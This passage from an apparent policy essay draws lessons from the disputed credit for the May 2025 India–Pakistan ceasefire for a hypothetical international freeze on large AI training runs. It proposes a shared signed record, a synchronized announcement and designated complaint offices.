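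The dispute could also use up the time inspectors need to stop a real violation. At the 200,000-chip site in the earlier example, they had four days left to stop the run. If A sent its complaint to C, and B spent two days denying that C had any standing, the inspectors would have only two days left.

Even a small risk of misdirected complaints adds up. If each of the six false alarms expected during the freeze had a 5% chance of reaching an office that did not think it had to answer, the chance of this happening at least once would be

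1 − 0.95^6 ≈ 26%

The 5% is invented.

### Why governments may want to leave the credit unclear

Ambiguity about who brokered de-escalation lets each government defend the outcome at home. India has long insisted that it will deal with Kashmir only bilaterally, so it would have found it very hard to sign a joint text that credited the United States with mediation. Pakistan wants other countries involved in Kashmir and had little reason to endorse a text that denied them any role. Without a joint text that settled the question, Indian officials could tell voters that Indian arms had forced Pakistan to stop, and Pakistani officials could say that they had retaliated first and then listened to friendly countries.

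Negotiating a formula that satisfied everyone might have taken days, while the air strikes continued. On 10 May the DGMOs needed only an afternoon telephone call, and the halt took effect 85 minutes after the call began. Dawn's *Pak-India DGMOs discuss ceasefire in 1st round of talks* (2025) reports that they spoke again on 12 May as planned. Four days later, Pakistan said the ceasefire was still holding, despite the accusations made on the first night.

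This record doesn't show that ambiguity was necessary. The DGMOs had agreed on a stopping time before any government publicly claimed credit, although both sides may have counted on being free to describe the agreement as they liked. Ambiguity also caused diplomatic friction. Modi felt he had to correct Trump in June 2025, and their governments were still contradicting each other more than a year later.

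India and Pakistan had avoided most of this trouble in February 2021, when their directors general of military operations agreed to an earlier ceasefire along the disputed border in Kashmir and issued a joint statement that named no mediator. Two months later, the Emirati ambassador to Washington said his country had helped bring about the ceasefire. By then the dispute over credit could do little harm, because both armies had already published the same text. Governments can therefore state the terms precisely without naming the broker.

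In the freeze, B's leaders might refuse to admit that pressure from A had made them stop training runs, while A's leaders might not want to owe C anything. Each side could give its own account of how the freeze came about, but it would be unsafe for their accounts to differ on the size limit, the start time or the list of sites.

### Three remedies for a freeze

The parties could first keep a shared record of the final text, when each side accepted it, and every later message about compliance, all with reference numbers and digital signatures. A and B would each hold a copy. C could hold a hash of the text, which would expose any later change, and nobody would have to acknowledge C as the broker.

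Times in the record should be in Coordinated Universal Time. Officials in time zones half an hour apart, such as India's and Pakistan's, could otherwise take "five o'clock" to mean different times. On 100,000 chips, an extra half-hour of training adds about 7 × 10^22 FLOP, less than a thousandth of the ceiling. But a power meter would show that training continued after the agreed stop, and A might call that a breach.

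Such a record would have resolved some questions about 10 May, such as when Pakistan first asked to talk and whether India replied, but it would not have shown whether an American tariff threat changed anyone's mind. Governments may also dislike keeping one. A commander who wants to complete more strikes before answering would prefer to have no record that the request arrived at 9:30. The parties could keep the record confidential and open it only to settle a dispute about compliance.

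An agreed announcement is a less reliable remedy, because leaders want to speak first and no agreement can make them wait. A, B and C would publish the same two or three sentences at the same minute, stating the limit, the start time and the duration, but not who had persuaded whom. On 10 May 2025, India's announcement came at least an hour and a half after the DGMOs' call began, and the secrecy in between gave others time to announce first. The parties to a freeze could publish the text as soon as both had accepted it and set the stopping time a few hours later, so that operators had time to save their models' parameters and halt their runs. If C then described the deal differently, everyone could compare its statement with the published text.

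Finally, the parties should agree on who receives complaints. A and B would each name one duty office, with a deputy, and the agreement would specify who has to act. B would have to answer complaints about sites in B. If a complaint concerned a B company's run in C, C would have to cut off the run and preserve the records, and B would have to find out what its government knew. C could receive a copy of every complaint, but sending one to C alone would not count as notice to B.

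This requires almost no spending and no new technology, so it is the best of the three to settle first. It would not stop a government from making an accusation at a press conference, as India did on the first night, before its reported hotline message. The agreement could require private notice some hours before any public accusation, to give the other side time to check whether a run exceeded the limit. A government that expected to lose the argument might ignore that rule, and the Thai and Cambodian experience suggests that a signed text would not restrain it for long.
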